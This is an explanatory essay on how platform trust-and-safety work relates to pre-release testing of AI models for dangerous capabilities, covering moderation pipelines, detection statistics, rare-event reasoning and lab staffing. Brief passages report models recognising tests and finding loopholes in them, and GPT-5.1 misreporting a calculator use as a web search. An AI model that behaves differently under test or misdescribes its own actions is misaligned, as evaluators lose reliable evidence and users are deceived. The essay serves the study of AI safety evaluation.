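# Platform trust and safety and the assessment of dangerous AI capabilities before harm occurs

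## What do trust and safety teams do, and what is a capability assessment?

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for the teams and practices that set and enforce an online service's rules against abuse. The work covers fraud on marketplaces, spam in email, harassment and child abuse imagery on social networks and, since the arrival of chatbots, attempts to misuse AI models. A capability assessment tests which harmful tasks an AI model could do, or help a person do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Large AI developers now do both kinds of work, sometimes within one team. The two practices have different histories, and it is an open question whether trust and safety work would have led to capability assessments.

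### A department before it was a field

The term "trust and safety" can mean a department, a subject of research or a business function. *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023), an overview from the Atlantic Council think tank, lists several definitions. One makes it an umbrella term for the teams that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. Another makes it the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, often by using products exactly as designed. A longer one includes user rights and brand protection as well as managing risks from content and conduct.

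Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, explain how they tried to settle the industry's vocabulary by drawing up a glossary for the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies. An Argentine research centre on freedom of expression replied that trust and safety did not look like a discipline, only "a way of grouping certain practices within private corporations". That seems right as a description of how the work developed. Trust and safety staff include lawyers, engineers, social workers, customer service people and former law enforcement officers.

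Fraud and spam arrived almost as soon as online shopping and email did. Blogs and comment boxes then brought hate speech, harassment, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. At first, network administrators and volunteers dealt with much of this. According to Badiei and colleagues, social media companies began writing and enforcing content policies centrally in about 2004, with increasing automation. The work is older than the name "trust and safety", which the Atlantic Council says emerged in the fifteen years before 2023.

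For most of that time the companies kept their internal rules private, because they feared teaching abusers how to evade them and because moderators had received threats. Practitioners shared what they knew informally until a 2018 conference brought them together to share facts and data about their work in public. Much of the evidence from before 2018 never left the companies, which matters for any claim about what the field did or did not foresee.

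### One post, from upload to appeal

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) is the clearest public account of how platforms moderate content. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble, and used those discussions to describe a simplified process that no single service follows exactly. The process might begin, for example, when a user uploads a short video offering concert tickets that do not exist.

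Before the user uploads the video, the service already has a written policy against fraud, usually with a short version for the public and a much more detailed one for moderators. During the upload, software compares the video with databases of known forbidden material and blocks it if it matches. These databases mostly hold child abuse imagery, terrorist propaganda and copyrighted works, so the ticket video passes, and other people can watch it within seconds.

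The company can now learn of it from a viewer's report or from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to predict whether a new item breaks a rule. People in the field call detection by classifier "proactive" because it does not wait for a complaint, though by then the user has already tried to break the rule. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) teaches in its curriculum that services tend to choose proactive enforcement for abuse that is severe, disruptive, widely unwanted and easy to define. Spam and child abuse imagery both meet this description, and some services look for such imagery even in private chats. For milder or less clearly defined offences, services often wait for a report, but this fails when everyone involved is content, as in a private group that trades in drugs, whose members will not report one another.

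Either way, the video joins a queue for review. Moderators cannot look at everything at once, so an algorithm ranks the items, perhaps by how bad the suspected harm is or how many people are likely to see it. Many services leave the video up in the meantime. This avoids wrongly removing innocent posts, but it also gives the ticket seller time to find more victims.

A moderator then checks the video against the detailed guidelines and decides what to do. Deletion is the most common outcome, and many users face no further penalty. The service can also add a warning label, show the video to fewer people, suspend the account, cut off its earnings or, in serious cases, contact the police. The seller can usually appeal. On some services, the person who reported the video can also appeal if the moderator leaves it up.

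The last step leads back to the first. If the seller switches to offering insurance on tickets and the moderators find no rule that fits, the policy team writes one. The classifier, however, needs examples before it can help. The Atlantic Council notes that it is hard to build a reliable classifier without a large set of already identified violations. Companies also tend to build their tools piece by piece, as they become aware of each harm.

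Some services run their classifiers before publication, many remove spam without human review, and a few have people check every item before it is published. Teams also review new features for possible abuse before launch, which is close to what the field calls safety by design. Still, Ofcom concludes that services have generally built these processes to limit how many people see forbidden material, and that they cannot guarantee nobody will see it.

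### Where the reports come from

Outsiders find it hard to learn how much each detection method contributes. Pfefferkorn (2022) asked the services directly for *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety. She sent a questionnaire to 58 people with ties to more than 50 companies and organisations, and analysed the answers that 13 people at 11 of them gave between April and June 2021. The services ranged from a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about two billion.

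All 13 respondents said their service relied on reports of abuse. Twelve accepted reports inside the app, and ten accepted them from outside it. Ten had people review content. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata, meaning information about an account or message other than the message's content, such as how many messages the account sends per minute. Fewer limited group size or how many times a user could forward something.

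She then asked which of three methods each service found most useful against twelve kinds of abuse. The table gives the number of respondents who chose each method. The rest did not know, said the question did not apply or declined to answer.

| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
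| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| False or misleading information | 0 | 3 | 5 |

User reports ranked first or tied for first in every row except child abuse imagery, where services can match uploads against a database of known pictures. But matching cannot find a new picture until a human reviewer has added it to the database.

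Pfefferkorn received only thirteen answers. She acknowledges that most came through her own and her supervisor's contacts, and that the questionnaire never defined "most useful". Some platforms' published figures also seem to conflict with hers. YouTube reported that automated systems flagged the vast majority of spam comments in late 2020, and Pinterest credited such systems with about two-thirds of the posts it removed for hate speech. Her results and the platforms' figures could both be right if automated systems catch most abuse and users catch what those systems miss. Classifiers have also improved since 2021, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

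It does seem clear that these methods start when a person or a program notices something that somebody has already posted, sent or done. Limits on groups and forwarding are different, since they slow down abuse that nobody has yet committed. One respondent said that users kept reporting "business misuse" through an in-app menu that had no such option. This is a fair example of how platforms learn about a new kind of abuse, through complaints from people who have run into it.

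### Testing for a harm that has not happened

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a capability assessment as a set of procedures for finding out whether a model has abilities that could raise the risk of very severe harm. Assessors have no complaint to start from. The assessments usually cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people in charge of it.

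A capability assessment begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what stops them today. Developers write it with specialists, using historical cases and guesses about what models will soon be able to do. The specialists might judge, for instance, that novices who want to make a biological weapon fail for lack of laboratory skill. The developer then needs a task that stands in for the laboratory work. A set of biology exam questions is quick to run but gives weak evidence. Developers can learn much more from a trial in which novices practise a harmless version of the work, though it is slow and expensive. They often start with the quick test and may stop there if the new model scores below an older one that they already consider safe.

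A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. In this effort, called elicitation, testers improve the prompts, give the model tools and sometimes train it further to find out what a patient and skilled user would get out of it. They also need a baseline, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds no danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical threats.

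The remaining part is the capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to strengthening safeguards or holding the model back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Setting the threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company with a finished product to decide that a worrying result is tolerable.

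Companies differ in how much of this they promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and seven contained a commitment to full elicitation. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the threshold it calls Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. Under OpenAI's own rules, this finding required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

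### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) had most of these parts, though its task was harmless. It tested how much Claude could help people who weren't robotics experts control a robot they had never used. The company randomly divided eight employees into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot that had to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other relied on the internet and each other.

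The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. Next they had to connect their own computers to its camera and laser sensor and write a program to drive it. Finally they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Researchers call this kind of advantage from access to a model "uplift".

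Neither team's robot fetched the ball on its own, though the one programmed with Claude's help found it and walked up to it. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot. The other team believed some wrong advice online, gave up the easiest connection method and struggled until the organisers offered a hint. The hint probably narrowed the measured gap between the teams. But the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have hampered the team without it and widened the gap. With two teams and a single day, the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement. Anthropic also set no threshold at which a result would have obliged it to act.

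Within a year, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and let it work alone in the second phase of *Project Fetch*. The 2025 model had been unable to do them without people. In under ten minutes, the new model finished the four tasks that both human teams had completed, which had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361. It still could not nudge the ball back. Ilie and colleagues thought it very likely that it would have succeeded with more time and some extra software around the model, which is why elicitation matters so much. A failure in an assessment applies to one model and one amount of effort, and the result can go out of date in ten months.

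### One request, two tests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a flaw in a company's server and write a program that breaks in through it.

A tester with a trust and safety background does policy testing, which checks whether the model follows the rule against helping with unauthorised intrusion. The tester sends the request bluntly, then in ambiguous wording, then spread over a long conversation, and the model passes if it refuses. The tester also sends related but innocent requests, such as a student's question about why servers have such flaws, because refusing those is a fault too. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such tests on subjects including child exploitation and self-harm, along with exercises in which outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation or mental health look for weak points. One such exercise, before the 2024 American election, examined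 when Claude might give outdated voting information, and Anthropic responded by adding a banner that sent users to an authoritative source.

To measure the model's capability, a tester gives it the same request in an isolated simulation of a company network. A refusal is a problem here because it hides what the model could have done. The Frontier Model Forum lists distinguishing refusals from inability among the conditions for a fair comparison. The tester may therefore use a version without the usual safeguards, supply hacking tools, and allow many attempts. The tester may then measure how often the model gets in and how much better it does than tools already on the market.

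The first tester checks whether the system broke a rule, and the second checks what it could do for a determined user. The two tests can give opposite results. A model may agree to help break into a server but write a program that does not work, so it fails the policy test without putting the server at risk. Another may refuse every wording the tester can think of and still be highly skilled at breaking into computer systems. Safety then depends on nobody finding a wording that works and nobody stealing the model.

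In 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms that show this difference. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The two will respond differently to a request to break into the server, though their underlying ability is the same. Results on policy tests can also get worse from one model to the next for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic found undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often with the later Mythos 5.1 than with its recent models. That finding is about conduct and doesn't show how much damage any of those responses could have done.

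In practice, trust and safety work and capability assessment overlap. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, puts a model in the lowest risk class for weapons if the model does not respond to questions about them, which treats good behaviour as lack of ability. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, harms that social platforms also deal with. METR found no capability threshold in Cohere's policy or in those of two other companies. At Anthropic, the team that enforces the usage policy also takes part in uplift testing for weapons and cyberattacks, while separate research teams study more distant dangers, such as AI that does AI research by itself.

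### Who would have done it anyway?

Today's organisation charts therefore cannot show where capability assessment came from. A trust and safety team that runs such tests in 2026 may have extended its own habits, or it may have taken over a practice that other people brought into the company. Some of those people went into AI because they feared a catastrophe. Without them, would teams whose work starts from reports and violations have begun to test models for abilities that nobody had yet abused?

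If trust and safety teams would have started testing for dangerous capabilities on their own only a year or two later, then the people who feared catastrophe mostly changed the timing, and the practice should survive their leaving. If the teams would not have, the tests depend on a motive that handling ordinary abuse does not supply, and a government or company cannot count on moderation departments to continue them. Knowing who tested first is weak evidence either way, since someone else may have been about to do the same. Better evidence would come from cases where trust and safety staff found a dangerous capability before it had harmed anyone, and nobody outside their field was pressing them to act.

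## Why does a count of past harm say little about a new capability?

People who moderate platforms or test AI models for dangerous abilities often call their work proactive. The word has at least four meanings, which differ in how much has to go wrong before anyone acts.

In the most common sense, a platform acts proactively if it removes the video advertising non-existent concert tickets before a viewer reports it, even if thousands of people have already watched it. It does better if it stops the video before publication. TSPA's definition covers both enforcement before anyone flags the content and enforcement before the content becomes available. According to Ofcom, people check every item before publication on the pornography site PornHub and the children's app Lego Life. A platform can also act before it launches a product, for example by designing a new marketplace so that unverified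 accounts cannot sell tickets. In all of these cases, somebody already knows about ticket fraud.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy on catastrophic risks, uses "proactive" in a different sense. A footnote defines it as aiming to develop the science "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". Nobody had yet caused a catastrophe with a language model, so OpenAI had no case to catch early. All content policies are forward-looking, as Ofcom observes, because they apply to posts that may not exist yet. But a rule against ticket fraud covers further cases of a known offence, while OpenAI was trying to prepare for a first case.

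### What a 98% success rate leaves out

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a figure for how much it finds before users complain. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the formula:

proactive rate = items Meta acted on before users reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on

If Meta acts on 1,000 items and found 980 of them before anyone reported them, its proactive rate is 98%. The rate leaves out violations that nobody found, so it stays at 98% however many there were. If there were 50, Meta acted on about 95% of all violations, and if there were 50,000, it acted on less than 2%.

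Meta warns that the rate does not reflect violations it missed, how long it took to find the others, or how many people saw them before Meta found them. The rate can also change without any change in Meta's detection. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, and Meta spots the link before any user reports it. Added to the 1,000 items above, those posts would raise the rate from 98% to 99.9998% until the attack ended. Better tools for user reports could lower it.

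Meta still publishes the share of its removals that it made before anyone reported the content. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It removed the rest, nearly 13 million, only after a report, and the number it never removed is unknown.

Meta prefers another measure, prevalence, which is the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2021) argued that counting removals was the wrong way to judge its work on hate speech, and noted that hate speech prevalence had fallen to 5 views in every 10,000. Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on safety and security, said on a press call (Meta, 2022) that the company prefers prevalence because it includes views of posts that Meta missed altogether and of posts that it caught too slowly.

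This is a real improvement because reviewers label a sample of content whether or not detection systems flagged it. The estimate still depends on how they label it. Measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. But sampling works for common offences. If hate speech accounts for 5 in every 10,000 views, a sample of 100,000 views should contain about 50 views of it.

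### Looking for one message in ten million

Suppose instead that one message in 10 million gives somebody real help towards a weapon. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would give that help 100 times a day. But an analyst who sampled 100,000 messages at a time would find an average of only one case per hundred samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the analyst would need to examine about 30 million messages.

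Tests before release have the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They partially addressed this by estimating how probable a harmful answer to each query was, rather than only recording whether one occurred. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and gives a harmful answer once, a single attempt would almost certainly show only a refusal, even though the probability of a harmful answer is 0.1%.

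On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest of these probabilities rose in a nearly straight line as the number of queries grew, so Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it. They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. A developer could therefore learn of a failure before it occurred in any test. But the method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that the model stays the same.

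### If nothing has gone wrong so far

Under a rule used in medicine, if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

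If each case has the same small probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after a clean record we can reject values of *p* above about 3/*n* at the usual 5% significance level.

A company whose chatbot has held a billion conversations without a catastrophe can thus put the upper limit at 3 in a billion. If the next 100 billion conversations are like the first billion, there could still be up to about 300 catastrophes, though the true number may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for its pessimism, which grows when people combine several such limits in one calculation.

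With a shorter record, the limit is much looser. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the exact calculation shows that nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28% per launch.

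All this assumes that the cases are independent and that the probability stays constant, conditions set out in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Neither holds for an AI service. Users copy one another, so a wording that gets past the safeguards on Monday may be in thousands of conversations by Friday. The company will also replace the model, which changes the probability.

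For harm to occur, a user must try to do something terrible, the model must give help that works, and the user must then carry out the plan. Replacing the model can change the second step. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt, so a billion conversations contain 100 attempts. If the model isn't good enough to help, the company will record no harm, however many people tried. Now suppose the next model gives working help in 30 of every 100 attempts. The users and their intent are the same, but 30 people in every billion conversations now have instructions that work. The company couldn't have predicted this from its record of past harm, because the count was zero due to the old model's lack of skill.

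Politicians have nonetheless relied on such records. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, arguing in part that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That was a fair description of the models then in use, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

OpenAI has tested how well past rates predict a new model's behaviour, though for ordinary misbehaviour, not catastrophes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often those replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing forbidden sexual content.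 For GPT-5.4, they compared this forecast with the simplest one, that each kind would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate on average than the simple forecast that each kind would keep its old rate. The simulation was closer than the simple forecast in only three of the nine kinds that stayed within a factor of 1.5 of their old rate, but in eight of the eleven that moved further. Twenty categories and one release are a small sample, but we should expect this pattern, because old counts are a good guide only where the new model behaves like the old one.

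### A flag that is almost always wrong

A company can avoid the sampling problem by running a classifier over every message, but the classifier's errors then become a problem. Suppose it detects 99% of real violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent messages. The table shows the results for a billion messages.

| How common the violation is | Real violations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
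|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 9,900,000 | 990,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | about 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 99 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but for the rarest violation only about one in 10,000 flags is correct, because there are so many more innocent messages for it to flag by mistake. At one minute per flag, a moderator would need more than 16,000 hours to find those 99 cases.

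An error rate of 0.1% is not too high for this example. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That rate is low, but 0.1% of 100 billion is still 100 million. Meta's figure is also for removal, which comes after flagging and is done more carefully.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If a different classifier with the same error rates looked at only the flagged messages, about 98 real cases and 1,000 false ones would remain, few enough for a small team of specialists to read. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and both may well misclassify a doctoral student's questions about a virus. Companies can also look at an account's whole history. Monitoring can therefore work even when violations are rare, but somebody must decide in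 advance that this particular violation is worth the expense.

### What the tools need before they can work

Moderation tools depend on earlier cases to different degrees. A hash database stores digital fingerprints of known pictures and videos, so it can detect only those items or close matches. A classifier can also recognise new items, but usually only after training on labelled examples. TSPA warns that artificial intelligence "never identifies all novel forms of abusive content and behavior".

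Classifiers now need fewer examples. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2021* (2022), Meta credited a system called Few Shot Learner, along with other advances, with letting it act on harmful content more quickly. Williams and colleagues went further and gave a language model written instructions for recognising each kind of misbehaviour. A company can do this for a violation it has never seen, but somebody still has to think of the violation and describe it well enough for the model to recognise it.

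A written rule depends least on earlier cases. A policy team can forbid help with nerve agents before anyone asks for it. But Ofcom found that services change their policies after their moderators or specialist teams notice a new pattern, after outside events such as the misinformation of the Covid-19 pandemic, or after talking to industry bodies and experts. Of these, only talking to experts could easily reveal a danger that has no cases yet. A company also can't determine from a rule about what to forbid whether its next model could make a nerve agent easier to produce.

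### Why rare disasters end up at the bottom

Facebook (2019) justified its use of prevalence by arguing that content causes harm online "by being seen". This reasoning suits hate speech or graphic violence, where a post with a million viewers probably does more damage than one with ten. It suits a chatbot much less, because working instructions for a weapon can cause serious harm even if only one person reads them. If one view in 10 million were of such instructions, their prevalence would be 5,000 times lower than the 2021 figure for hate speech, and a team that ranked its problems by prevalence would hardly notice them.

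A team can instead multiply how often a harm happens by how bad it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An event that would cost $200 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year has an expected cost of $20 million a year. A scam that takes $100 from each of 100,000 people each year costs $10 million a year. The event's expected cost is twice the scam's, but in almost every year a team that counts cases will record 100,000 for the scam and none for the event.

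A serious objection to this argument is that the one in 10,000 is made up. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from future human-level AI is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If the probability were one in a million instead, the expected cost of my imaginary event would fall to $200,000 and the scam would deserve far more attention. The argument shouldn't settle a company's budget, because changing an unknown number can reverse its conclusion.

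A capability assessment avoids part of this difficulty. Assessors can investigate today whether an existing model can do one of the tasks an attacker would need, even if they don't know the probability of an attack. They will still need judgement to decide how much the answer matters.

Platforms consider more than frequency when they rank their work. According to Ofcom, Meta has disclosed that it decides which posts to review first by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm could be. TSPA advises having separate action plans for threats to life, child abuse and terrorism, which are rare compared with other abuse but often urgent. A trust and safety team can therefore take a rare harm very seriously once it has a category for it. But in Meta's system, only severity would get the weapons message reviewed sooner. The message isn't spreading, and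 with a flag that is right once in 10,000 times, it looks unlikely to break a rule.

### Evidence that is not a count of harm

So far the comparison has been with records of completed harm, but trust and safety teams also see failed attempts. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that evidence should include prediction, comparisons with other cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. A 2024 article led by Bommasani, which Casper and colleagues criticised, argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The report and the article are compatible if simulations and tests can meet that standard.

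These kinds of evidence bear on different steps towards harm. Attempts show what people want to do and how they go about it. A near miss can show what stopped them, for instance that a user obtained a correct procedure but could not buy the equipment. Cases from other fields, such as past attempts to make biological weapons, show which steps are hard. All of this should improve a capability assessment. OpenAI's 2023 framework included monitoring for observed misuse as one way to find unforeseen threats.

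Real use can also reveal problems that no tester has imagined. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some "unknown unknowns" arise only when a model meets the full range of its users, and proposes using reasoning models to look for them in users' responses. Williams and colleagues give the example of "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Their analysis showed that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The behaviour was new, so it could not have appeared in the old replies, but it did appear when the new model answered the old prompts.

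That is strong evidence that past usage can help predict new behaviour, but the method has limits for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the method could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The weapons message in the example above is 50 times rarer than that. OpenAI also left out several kinds of traffic, including Temporary Chats and software that connects to its models directly, which someone planning a crime might well prefer. People may also ask a more capable model for things they would not have bothered to ask the old one. OpenAI accepts that past traffic may not match how people use such a model, though in this study the difference between old and new prompts caused less error than flaws in the simulation. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast for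 GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Tests can mislead too

Capability assessments also have such errors. Williams and colleagues find that the usual tests before release cover too few situations and use unrepresentative prompts, and that models can often recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time.

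Unrepresentative prompts are a serious fault in a test of how often a model will misbehave, but they matter less in a test of what it can do, which is meant to imitate a rare and determined user. In both kinds of test, it matters whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

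The same experts also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives inflated scores and unrealistic test settings as possible reasons. A model that answers every question on a virology exam may be of little help to a novice with a contaminated sample. If assessors treat the exam as proof of danger, they will restrict a model that biologists could have used.

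Mistakes in these tests are also harder to learn from. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with real traffic a few weeks later and found the 21-fold error. Nobody can do the same for a forecast that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, since we would expect a year without an attack whether the forecast was right or wrong. Assessors can check parts of the forecast, for example by running a trial with novices after a written exam, but they cannot check it against the harm itself.

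Companies must therefore act on results that they cannot fully confirm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, OpenAI's head of preparedness at the time argued that anyone who says a risk is not yet real needs a very good basis for the claim, and that finding out after a model has done damage may be too late.

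## How did platform trust and safety enter the AI labs?

Dave Willner was OpenAI's head of trust and safety from February 2022 to July 2023, before the company had a head of preparedness. His career spans most of the history of content moderation.

Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords, and then joined its original team of moderators (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Dave Willner*). In 2010 he and about a dozen colleagues were deleting naked pictures and posts praising Hitler by hand, guided by a one-page checklist. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* recounts that the team could not keep up, so Willner began to draft "community standards". These eventually ran to hundreds of pages, and thousands of moderators enforced them, most of them employed by outside contractors. Willner left Facebook in 2013 and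 joined Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he began working with OpenAI, at first as a consultant.

OpenAI was debating what to forbid, and had tightened its usage policy, before it had a head of trust and safety. In 2020 outside developers could build products on its language model, including Replika, an app for making AI companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. After an internal debate, the two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

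### Recruits from YouTube, Coinbase and TikTok

Anthropic also hired from trust and safety. Vinay Rao, its former Head of Safeguards, had led safety work at YouTube, Airbnb, Stripe and Google, in areas including online marketplaces, advertising and web spam, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*.

Some of the managers below that level have similar histories. Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations, led YouTube's policies on dangerous content and medical misinformation before moving to the audio app Clubhouse (McCourt School of Public Policy, *Colleen Reding Mearn*). Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had an earlier job at Google (RSA Conference, *Jacob Klein*). Ryn Linthicum led mental health policy at TikTok and now heads a group at Anthropic that covers child safety, mental health,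 human trafficking and adult content (ASU+GSV Summit, *Ryn Linthicum*).

Anthropic has also looked for this background in its engineers. In the job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, it asks for at least five years' experience, preferably in "integrity, spam, fraud, or abuse detection". The engineer would build systems to detect abuse, analyse users' reports, and pass patterns of abuse to the researchers who train the models. Social networks have no real equivalent to this last duty, because their posts are written by people rather than by a model the company can retrain.

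Google and Meta already had large trust and safety departments when they began to offer chatbots. A moderator who moved to an AI product there would have stayed with the same employer and may have left no public record of the move. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups and had to hire from outside, which is probably one reason their recruits are easier to find.

Many people also came to the labs from social media for jobs outside trust and safety, and may never have moderated content. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's new hires often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year from May 2024, describes a "very significant Meta → OpenAI pipeline" for engineers.

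### From posts to prompts

Moderating a chatbot involves many of the same steps as moderating the ticket seller's video. In the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, OpenAI describes written usage policies, automated classifiers, human reviewers and action against users who repeatedly break the rules. It treats these measures, along with the model, as part of the system whose safety it is describing. By 2022 OpenAI had classifiers for harms that platforms already moderated: erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used these classifiers to filter its models' training text.

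A chatbot company has to check both the user's request and the model's answer, while a social network mainly has to check the post. A user may ask for something forbidden and get a refusal, or ask an innocent question and get a dangerous answer. OpenAI immediately bans accounts that request or upload child abuse material, whatever the model answers, and reports the requests and uploads to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports.

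Some of the tools come from outside organisations that serve the whole industry. OpenAI looks for child abuse material using a classifier from Thorn, a child protection charity, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Other measures exist because ChatGPT has partly become a platform. OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act lists sanctions such as disabling the link to a shared conversation, keeping a customised chatbot out of its store and removing posts from its forums. Any company that added a store and a forum to its product would need similar measures, regardless of whom it had hired.

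OpenAI also adopted prevalence as a measure, though it counted users, whereas Meta counts views. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff examined a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

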